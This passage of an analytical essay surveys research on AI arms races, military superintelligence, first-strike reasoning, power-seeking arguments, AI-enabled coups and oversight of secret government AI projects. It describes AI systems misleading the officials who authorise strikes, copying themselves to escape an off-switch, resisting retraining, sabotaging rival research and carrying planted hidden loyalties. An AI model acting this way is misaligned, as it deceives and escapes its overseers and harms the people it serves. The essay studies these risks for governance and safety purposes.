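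Whether four weeks is a long time depends on how fast the leading system improves. Bostrom expects the gap between leader and follower to grow, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence may slow down, which would let the follower catch up. If the follower learned that the leader's AI had begun to improve itself, it might also start its own AI prematurely, and there could then be two hurried systems instead of one.

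### The merger with national defence

Turchin and Denkenberger compare an AI that turns on its makers early with one that cooperates. The first has to escape and improve itself at the same time, while its makers try to stop it. The cooperative AI has fewer enemies, and its makers can repair it if it crashes. It should therefore grow faster, and a close race would favour teams whose owners and AI both want the AI to gain power over others. Turchin and Denkenberger think those owners would most likely be military.

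Armed forces, meanwhile, would hand over more of their work to AI, including drones, logistics, targeting and strategic planning. They have often left basic research to others and then invested heavily once a field looked promising, as they did with rockets and computers in the 1940s. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the two trends together to produce a military superintelligence.

The AI could move from defence to attack without rebelling against its owners. It would do what they wanted until they had won together, though it might turn on them afterwards. Until then, its attacks would be its owners' unilateral use of it, and Turchin and Denkenberger think the owners of even a perfectly aligned AI would probably use it to seek domination. An AI with military help would have fewer internal enemies, but this advantage matters only if the race is close. It would not be enough to beat a civilian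 laboratory with a two-year lead.

Turchin and Denkenberger also predict that the AI's values would drift. A system uses the tools it already has and that have worked before, so an AI that is better at violence than at negotiation will tend to choose violence. It could also devote so many resources to preparing for future wars that it never returns to its original purpose. They compare this to the Soviet Union, which put enormous resources into its military instead of workers' welfare, and to arms industries that lobby governments for more military action.

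These comparisons are weaker than they look. Arms companies lobby because their owners and employees profit from weapons, and an AI need not have any such interest. Bostrom also lists keeping one's current aims as an instrumental goal, so an AI that foresaw the drift would have a reason to resist it. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that foresight is not enough with several rivals. Scientists predicted the dangers of a nuclear arms race in 1945 and could not stop it. That is a good reason to expect an AI to keep arming, but it doesn't show that the AI would come to value arms for their own sake.

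The owners' values could be just as important. If most teams decline to start a self-improving AI, the team that goes ahead is probably unusually fond of risk or power. An AI aligned with that team would share those preferences. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but the problem here is the team's character as well as its judgement.

### When a first strike pays

The move from defence to attack can happen without any change of values, because a longer period of protection can be enough. Suppose an AI guards something worth 100, and each year a rival has a 2% chance of destroying it. The AI could strike first at a cost of 20, which would remove 80% of the risk. Over *n* years, the expected loss that the strike prevents is

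*S* = 0.8 × 100 × (1 − 0.98^*n*)

| Years of protection | Chance of destruction without a strike | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit of striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6 | −18.4 |
| 10 | 18% | 14.6 | −5.4 |
| 15 | 26% | 20.9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 64% | 50.9 | 30.9 |

Over one year, the strike causes more than twelve times the expected loss it prevents. Over fifty years, it prevents an expected loss of about 51, so an AI that considered only expected loss would attack, even though the rival had become no more hostile. The break-even point comes in the fifteenth year.

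The table compares striking now with never striking, but the AI could also wait. Waiting a year adds about 1.6 in risk. If there were a 10% chance that a treaty or a better defence would make the strike unnecessary during that year, waiting would save an expected 2, so it would be the better choice. Waiting becomes less attractive if the rival is quickly getting stronger and a later strike might fail.

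The figure of 20 for the harm from a strike also has to include everything that could go wrong. If the strike had a one-in-three chance of provoking the loss it was meant to prevent, its expected harm would rise to about 53, and striking would be worse than waiting, even over fifty years. An AI that valued the lives of people on the other side would have to count those lives too. The calculation shows that a long horizon can turn a small threat into a reason to attack, but not that this reason will usually be sufficient.

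### A rule that only humans may authorise a strike

Suppose the builders add a rule that the AI may strike only if a human authorises it. The strike still causes a loss of 20 and prevents a loss of 51, so the AI has the same reason to want it, and whether it strikes without authorisation depends on whether the rule can stop it.

If the builders write the rule as a penalty for striking without permission, the penalty has to exceed the net benefit of striking, which is about 31 over fifty years. If the AI were guarding something worth 1,000 and nothing else changed, the penalty would have to exceed 489. A penalty large enough for an AI guarding a power station might therefore be too small for one guarding a whole country. An absolute ban would avoid this problem, but the builders would have to define a strike. Blocking traffic from a rival's server is clearly defensive and breaking in to shut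 it down is an attack, but secretly placing dormant code on it in case of a future war is harder to classify.

The AI could also obey the rule and still bring about a strike by persuading the people who give permission. They would probably rely on it for estimates of the threat. If it reported that the rival's yearly chance of attacking was 10% instead of 2%, the benefits of a strike would appear to outweigh the harms within three years. Turchin and Denkenberger warn of a strategic AI that advises its commanders to strike now or lose forever. Requiring officials to approve every strike is a weak safeguard if they cannot check such claims.

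Speed would put pressure on the humans to weaken the rule themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger compare a war between two military AIs to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market fall partly caused by automated trading. Two systems that had been stable for years could start exchanging cyberattacks within minutes or even milliseconds. A government that expected such a war might authorise certain strikes in advance, and the AI would then be acting with permission even though nobody had decided on that particular attack.

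A more ambitious solution is an AI that generally defers to its operators, accepting correction and shutdown whenever they ask. This is hard to build into a defensive AI because its enemies would also want to shut it down. It has to reject forged orders and protect the channel through which real ones arrive. If a rival bribed the officer who held the codes, the operators would presumably want the AI to refuse that officer's orders. But an AI that can decide which officers are legitimate could decide wrongly. Even perfect deference would not stop the operators from using the AI unilaterally.

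### Goals with limits

Giving the AI a smaller job is another way to avoid the first-strike calculation. An AI that had to protect the grid for only one year, and cared about nothing afterwards, would save only 1.6 by striking. Discounting future losses would also help. If the AI counted each year's losses 10% less than the previous year's, striking would save less than 14, even over an unlimited period.

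Time limits don't prevent every kind of excess. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes a powerful AI that has to clean the dust from exactly one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work to rule out any error. An AI guarding a grid for one year could behave similarly if it had to make an attack as unlikely as possible. Its builders would do better to specify an acceptable level of risk, such as 2% a year, and tell it to stop once it reaches that level.

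However, limits reduce the protection the AI provides. In the example, an AI that considered each year separately would never strike, and over fifty years its owner would face a 64% chance of losing what the AI guarded. A relaxed owner could accept this risk and spend the time looking for a treaty. A government that built the AI out of fear would be tempted to extend the horizon or lower the acceptable risk, and either change would make a strike more attractive. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest building AI systems that never create new subgoals, but they note that others could gain an advantage by ignoring this restriction.

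### Whether power is a convergent goal

Turchin and Denkenberger assume that an AI will pursue whatever helps it achieve its aims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an AI would not necessarily pursue something just because it would help. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. People who fear an AI takeover need the third claim, but he thinks their arguments mostly support the first.

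Money would help a person with many of his goals, but if he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law, he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way. Anyone who claims it would not has to show that its concern for people is extremely weak, and examples of small errors in training are not evidence of that.

Thorstad also examines the best-known attempt to prove mathematically that AI would seek power, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a state *s* roughly as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

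Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V** is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the agent cares about later rewards. They prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer. Shutdown leaves an agent only one option, so it is rarely the best choice.

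For example, suppose an AI can end up in one of three states, two running and one shut down, and the rewards for these states are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible assignments, so in the other four the AI does better by avoiding it. With 99 running states and one shutdown state, shutdown would be best in only 1% of assignments.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes its implications. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and only for agents that barely discount the future (γ close to 1), which excludes an AI that discounts it by 10% a year. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would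 tend to go there. Anyone who finds this absurd has reason to distrust the counting method when it is applied to shutdown too.

His most important objection is that builders do not pick an AI's goals at random. A man who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of rearranging the man's values would make him a criminal, but we can infer very little from this about how likely he was to become one. Similarly, an AI's preference for being shut down over harming people may be rare among all possible preferences and still be a likely result of good training.

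Thorstad is less convincing when he cites the behaviour of actual models. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do with real powers and a difficult task. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, so it could still happen even if he is right.

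Thorstad's criticism seriously weakens the idea that almost any AI would try to take over the world, but it does less to show that a defensive AI would be safe. Its builders deliberately give it a goal that conflicts with rivals' goals, so nobody has to prove that the conflict would arise by itself. The AI could also start a war by disabling one foreign data centre, which is far less than permanently disempowering humanity. Whether it would do so depends on how much weight it gives to law, human life and its operators' wishes, as Thorstad's bank example suggests.

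### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

The scenario in which one AI quickly overpowers everyone also assumes that the AI would improve itself. Salib, a law professor, argues that it would often have good reasons not to. An AI that builds a more capable version of itself faces much the same problem humans face when they build AI, because the new version may have different goals and be too powerful to stop.

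Salib describes an AI that learned to make paper clips by bending metal and came to value the bending itself. If it trained a better successor with the same rewards, the successor might find casting more efficient and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it would be wasting metal. Giving the successor the original instructions therefore would not guarantee that it had the same goals. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

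Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gained three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself and aligning its successors. Salib considers that order the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger before it could do anything about it. He predicts that progress would then level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

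This is a real objection to the idea that a self-improving AI would suddenly take over, but it offers little reassurance if people are directing the improvements. Salib recognises that humans could make AI superhuman. A government that feared a rival would have strong reason to do so, whether or not its current system would choose to improve itself.

The same reasoning could lead a cautious AI to attack. If more capable systems threaten it, so does other people's research into them. Salib suggests that such AIs might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or produce false results to mislead them. He presents this as a way AI might save humans from building something worse, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect much the same attacks from an AI eliminating its competitors. A defensive AI that refused to improve itself might therefore still attack its own laboratory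 or a foreign one.

Salib thinks AIs could agree to hold back more easily than humans can, because they might show each other their code. Turchin and Denkenberger consider the same idea and point out that code can be faked.

### When humans and AI each fear the other's first move

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model of war to study the kind of standoff between humans and AI that Rendall and colleagues describe. In the model, two sides are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, one side wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of them. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that side and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the other. With equal chances and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4.

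Goldstein gives several reasons why humans and AI might fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war. Many humans may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Even if both sides know the odds, war can break out when the balance of power is changing.

Suppose humans have an 80% chance of defeating an AI now but only a 20% chance later. Each period's resources are worth 1, war destroys a fifth of them in both periods, and the winner of a war now controls what remains in both. Fighting now is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to the humans. The AI could offer them everything in the first period, but in the second it would need to give them only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to keep them from fighting. That totals 1.16, which is less than they would expect from fighting now. Both sides would prefer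 a deal that gave the humans 1.3 of the total of 2, because the AI would keep 0.7 and could expect only 0.32 from war. But the humans have no way to ensure that the AI will keep its promise once it is stronger.

The humans then have a motive for a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The AI can foresee this and may strike before they do, so each side's preparations would give the other a better reason to attack. In the earlier first-strike example, if fear of the AI raised its rival's yearly chance of attacking from 2% to 10%, a strike would become worthwhile within three years instead of fifteen.

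Goldstein calls this a commitment problem. Unlike Jervis's security dilemma, it arises between sides whose goals really conflict, even if they understand each other perfectly. Some of Goldstein's examples fit both descriptions. An off-switch, for instance, would make humans feel safer but leave the AI less able to pursue its goals. If the AI copied itself elsewhere to escape the switch, humans would be less safe. Goldstein notes that compromise over the switch is difficult because any agreement would change the balance of power.

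A war between humans and an AI could be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies often spare each other's civilians partly because each side has civilians to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in return, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that existing law makes such a conflict more likely. An AI is its owner's property, so a company can reprogram or replace an AI whose goals it finds only partly satisfactory. An AI capable of planning would expect this and resist, which would give humans a stronger reason to shut it down. In their model, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is harder to escape than Jervis's stag hunt because each side gains by attacking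 even a peaceful opponent.

Promising never to switch the AI off would not solve the problem, because humans could not make that promise credible as the AI grew more capable. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI might then provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it liked. Each exchange would be small enough for courts to enforce, and the prospect of many more would make peace more valuable than winning a conflict.

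The proposal applies only while each side has something to gain and something to fear from the other. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* compared a vastly superior AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein accepts that his model doesn't cover such a system, and Salib and Goldstein limit their model to AI of very roughly human ability.

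Even within that range, a secret defensive AI would be a poor candidate for trade, because it could hardly sue in open court or choose its own customers while its owner was hiding its existence. Goldstein's other main proposals are to measure better what AI can do and to cap how quickly it improves. A government could measure its own system in secret, but a cap would require the government to give up some of the lead it built the system to gain.

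## Whether a secret project would concentrate power

Even if a government's defensive AI obeys every order and never attacks anyone on its own initiative, the people who command it could turn it on their own country. An AI that finds flaws in a foreign rival's software can also find them in the phones of judges, journalists and opposition politicians.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, which was far beyond the systems of April 2025. Its evidence is the history of ordinary coups, some early experiments on deceptive AI, and reasoning about scenarios. Forethought worries most that AI could replace the people who might refuse an order, that it could have a hidden loyalty, and that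 a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. Forethought thinks mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader with robot soldiers would not have to persuade anyone. He might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

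An army would be unlikely to buy robots that openly served one person, but it might buy robots with ambiguous instructions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads an army to rush to buy such robots. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

Today human operators make sure that military AI is used legally. Robots that replaced those operators would sometimes have to refuse an order even if a commander insisted it was legal. That would restrain a leader who wanted to stage a coup, but it would also give up some human control over the robots, which could refuse a lawful order during a real attack.

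Secrecy adds little to this danger in the army, because a government could hardly deploy thousands of robot soldiers unnoticed. Secrecy matters more inside the AI project, where leaders could replace their researchers with AI one by one and outsiders wouldn't know how few people remained to object.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought judged that secretly building such a loyalty into a prominent model would still be very difficult, because the work took many people and the deception was easy to discover.

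Automated research could remove the first obstacle, because a project's director could order AI researchers to plant the loyalty without telling any human colleague. Each generation of AI could then pass it on to the next, until the armed forces were using systems that secretly obeyed the director.

Forethought illustrates this with a fictional national project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his staff with AI, then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. His AI adviser suggests making all future systems loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. He never set out to become a dictator, and at each step he could tell himself that he was protecting people.

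Auditors might find a hidden loyalty if they had AI about as capable as the project's and enough access to its training data and the inner workings of its models. Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. But a secret project would deny most auditors both the comparable AI and the access they need.

Secret projects often divide their work among separate teams to limit leaks. Forethought recommends dividing AI development this way so that nobody can influence every stage. This would make it harder for an ordinary engineer to plant a secret loyalty in the AI, but it would do much less to stop a director who can give orders to every team. It would also leave the engineers less able to see what the director was doing.

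### Keeping the strongest models

AI companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. Many employees can use these models now, but Forethought expects access to narrow as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could still demand a version without restrictions or monitoring to get more work done, and a head of state could demand one for national security.

A few months' head start could create a very large gap in AI ability. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, estimates a 40% chance that once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years of progress in four months. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Nobody has observed such a speedup, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a legislature told about a new model four months late could be hopelessly behind. Meanwhile, the people with access could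 get superhuman advice on propaganda, legal loopholes and which officials to replace first.

Secrecy worsens this problem more than the other two, because outsiders can't ask for access to a model they have never heard of. Forethought's main remedy is to give several independent groups access to the strongest models, which a government can't do while hiding the models from those groups.

Leaders could also respectably cite the foreign threat to justify each step, from turning auditors away to restricting competing companies. Katzke and Futerman list weakened democracy among the dangers of racing. Forethought thinks some leaders might consider seizing power only once they had a clear opportunity, so they need not have planned it from the start.

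If the country was far enough ahead, the consequences would extend beyond its borders. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough, in which case whoever had taken over the project would hold that power.

### One project or several

A government could gather all AGI development into one national project or regulate several companies and let them compete. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares these options for the United States and its allies. They call it a rough research note.

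A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams within the project might still compete. Regulation could slow the companies down without a merger. Competition also has benefits, since companies examine each other's systems for faults and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain the longer lead that Aschenbrenner wants. But China might centralise too, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically difficult to pause. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race.

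China would react only to what it noticed, so a fully secret project might not provoke a reaction. But a government could hardly take over the leading AI companies without anyone noticing. It could probably hide what the merged project had achieved, but not that the project existed. A secret project that left the companies alone would be easier to hide, and less dangerous at home because the companies would still have strong AI of their own.

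A single project would be better protected against theft in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew larger than all the companies combined, spies would have more staff and buildings to target. Forethought thinks a single project is more likely to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the means and a strong motive to steal them.

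The project would more clearly concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because the president would not have to divide his attention among several projects. The government could recreate some competition by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But it could cancel that policy at any time, whereas a company with competitors would lose customers if it stopped selling its best products.

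Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, though they are very unsure. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

### The case for a single accountable project

People who favour one project can point out that each additional project adds another chance of losing control of an AI. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. A single project with all five projects' chips and no outside critics might be riskier than any one of the five, but its risk would have to exceed 23% before the merger made a loss of control more likely.

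One authority could also apply the same rules everywhere. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a government project could set a single level of danger at which work must pause, without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. Voluntary commitments are weaker; for example, Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether governments should centralise AGI development.

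The weight these arguments deserve depends partly on how likely a loss of control is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger reduced that risk by a fifth but raised the risk of a coup by three percentage points. If the original risk of catastrophe was 10%, the merger would lower it by only two points, less than the increase in coup risk. If it was 50%, the merger would lower it by ten points, and the additional risk of a coup would be worth accepting.

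Yet some of the people most worried about losing control of AI oppose a national project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) believe the present course will probably end in catastrophe. They credit a US national project with central safeguards and with keeping dangerous models out of other hands, and they rate its risk of misuse by malicious or careless users as low. But they rate its risks of war, loss of control and permanent bad government as high, and list an arms race among its drawbacks. They prefer an internationally coordinated halt.

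Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores another possibility, in which several countries build AGI together. Foreign partners could expose a leader who tried to take over the project. But a government would be unlikely to invite other countries in if it was building the AI because it feared them.

### Which safeguards could work in secret

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safeguards mainly to prevent accidents and misuse. She leaves concentration of power outside her scope, though she wants plans for responding to an "internal coup," possibly with emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

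Some of the safeguards could work in complete secrecy because they need nobody outside the project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, though a longer halt would need approval from more senior people. An employee with a safety concern could take it to a three-person panel outside their chain of command, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar panel. Both safeguards would work only as long as the project's director tolerated them.

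A stronger measure is a board of technical experts, given its powers by an act of Congress, whose approval would be required for each major training run and each important new use of a model inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the idea partly on the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. That board has at most five members, no more than three from the same party, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. She also suggests an inspector general with the technical knowledge to audit the project. American inspectors general can demand records, hear complaints and report their findings to Congress. Public versions of their reports can leave out anything that would endanger national security.

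These measures are compatible with hiding the AI from foreign governments and the public. They would be useless if the president also hid it from Congress, because the board would not exist and the inspector general would have nobody to alert.

The board might also miss the danger of a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's role as far as possible to technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful itself. But an AI that reliably did whatever the director wanted could pass every safety test the board set. To prevent a coup, someone also has to check whose orders the AI follows and what those orders are.

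Secrecy rules out a few measures. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to tell China if it pauses because of a serious danger, ideally with evidence. Forethought would like to inform journalists, academics and allied governments where possible. Employees also need a lawful place to report wrongdoing. Existing American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer who had only noticed a strange change in an AI's instructions might struggle to prove such a danger.

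### Three people with access

Consider a secret project with 200 cleared staff. Its AI guards government networks, and only the director, the chief engineer and the head of security can change its instructions. One of them could tell it to report certain software flaws to him alone, then use those flaws to read his opponents' messages. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of trying something like this during the project. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one tries is 5.9%, and the other 197 employees might never find out.

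Suppose the system now logs every change. A log helps only if somebody else reads it. If each reader has an independent 5% chance of recognising an improper change and reporting it, 20 readers would catch it about 64% of the time, but two would catch it only about 10% of the time. Strict secrecy and replacing staff with AI both reduce the number of readers. Forethought recommends that government weapons research with powerful AI involve enough people for whistleblowers to notice a coup and warn outsiders.

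Requiring two signatures reduces the risk much further. At least two of the three would have to be willing, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

This risk is about fifty times lower than before, but the estimate assumes that the three people decide independently. If the director can dismiss the other two, each might sign half the time just because he asked. He would then get the signature he needed 75% of the time, and the overall risk would rise to about 1.5%. Forethought similarly warns that two people could conspire to write and approve malicious code. It suggests requiring the legislature's approval to appoint or dismiss people in top positions. The second signature would then be a stronger safeguard, because the director could no longer remove someone on his own for refusing to sign.

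Requiring two signatures could also cause a fatal delay during an attack. The project could therefore let any one of the three shut down or restrict the AI, and require two signatures only for changes that allow it to do more.

Suppose that every change to the AI's instructions or powers also went automatically to a legislative committee or a judge with security clearance. Employees could then lawfully warn someone outside the project, and the director could not control what the outsiders saw. But if the committee met once a month, the AI might carry out a bad instruction long before anyone read it. A three-day wait before any expansion of the AI's powers would give the outsiders time to object. The project would need an exception for emergencies, which a dishonest director could abuse, so emergency powers should expire within hours unless the outsiders renew them.

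The three people could get around all these rules by retraining the AI instead of changing its instructions. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from its files that no longer matches if someone alters them. A judge could keep the fingerprint without learning anything useful about how the model works, so this would suit a secret project. However, it would not reveal a loyalty that somebody had planted in the model before the judge received the fingerprint. Independent experts would still have to examine the model, its training data and the code that produced it.

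The judge also needs people to enforce a ruling. If the director ignored a court order, police or soldiers would have to stop him, and they couldn't if AI loyal to him had already replaced them. Outside oversight therefore has to begin early in the project, while the leaders still depend on other people.

A government that won't tell a committee or a court about the project for fear of leaks should have to explain why it trusts its employees with the system but can't trust these overseers with the log. If 200 people already knew the secret, telling 15 legislators and court officials would raise the number of possible leakers by 7.5%. Politicians may be easier targets for foreign spies than engineers are, but they would need to see only the log and a summary of what the AI could do.

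## Formal models of racing for security

Outside oversight takes time, and the leaders of a secret project will be reluctant to allow it if they think a foreign rival is close behind. How much safety they would give up depends on what they expect the rival to do, and the rival is guessing about them in the same way. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, to work out where such guesses lead. A formal model can show that certain beliefs and interests would produce a race, but not that anyone in Washington or Beijing has those beliefs, so its assumptions matter as much as its results.

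### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.9. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so in this example the chance of disaster is 70%.

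A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Skill matters more when μ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is 10 the most capable team will usually win anyway. When μ is close to 0, the teams differ in almost nothing but the risks they take, and they take no precautions.

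The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

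*s* = μ/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

Now suppose that everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It has no reason to try if the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or less, so the leader cuts its own safety to that level and wins. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead keeps its safety at only 0.3. In a third version, each team knows its own capability but not the others', and weaker teams take more risk. The formulas for the three versions give these chances of disaster:

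| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, two hostile teams that know nothing take every precaution, but if they can see each other's progress, the chance of disaster is 42%. A team that knows nothing must weigh a definite increase in danger against a small average improvement in its chances. A leader that can see a rival just behind knows the rival could win by cutting a few corners, so it cuts them first. The last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, is an exception, because full knowledge is safer there than each team knowing only its own capability.

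Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

Two governments that hide their progress from each other are in the middle column. The safest column requires teams that don't know their own capability, and a government that has built a working system will know a good deal about it. For two hostile teams with μ at 2, hiding progress lowers the risk from 42% under full knowledge to 33%, whereas halving their enmity while everything stays public lowers it to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which they suggest as one way to reduce enmity.

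The model also puts every team in the race from the start, so it can show how dangerous a race would be but not whether anyone would choose to enter one.

### Accelerate or hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study that choice for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries decide at the same moment whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. One of them is certain to succeed. The first to do so receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x* of coming first, where *x* is less than a half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war. Each country can then expect the following:

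| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but reduces its payoff by *c*. If coming first (*A*) is worth 100, coming second (*B*) is worth nothing, and *x* is 20%, the improvement is 30. When *c* is 20, a country gets 60 by accelerating alone and only 50 if both keep to the baseline. Both therefore accelerate and get 30 each, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 40, accelerating alone brings only 40, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because each country still does better by accelerating if the other does.

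The cost *c* appears in both cells of the right-hand column. Against a rival that is sure to accelerate, joining in is better by 30 whether *c* is 40 or 4,000. A large *c* matters only to a country that thinks its rival might hold back. It follows from the table that a country should hold back if the rival's chance of doing so is greater than

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*

This chance must exceed 10% when *c* is 300 and 75% when *c* is 40. When *c* is 20, no amount of trust is enough.

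Abraham and colleagues then let the two countries choose a pace for many rounds, with a chance *p* in each round that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, each country earns something from its progress so far. Let *C* be what a country earns per round if both keep to the baseline, and *F* what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

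((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

In the example with *c* at 20, the term in square brackets is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as a country earns 1.2 more per round under the baseline than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn more than 10 extra. An agreement that two governments can easily keep while AGI is remote may therefore break down as AGI gets closer. Even the condition at 10% may not hold, because a country that accelerates could also have better products to sell before AGI arrives.

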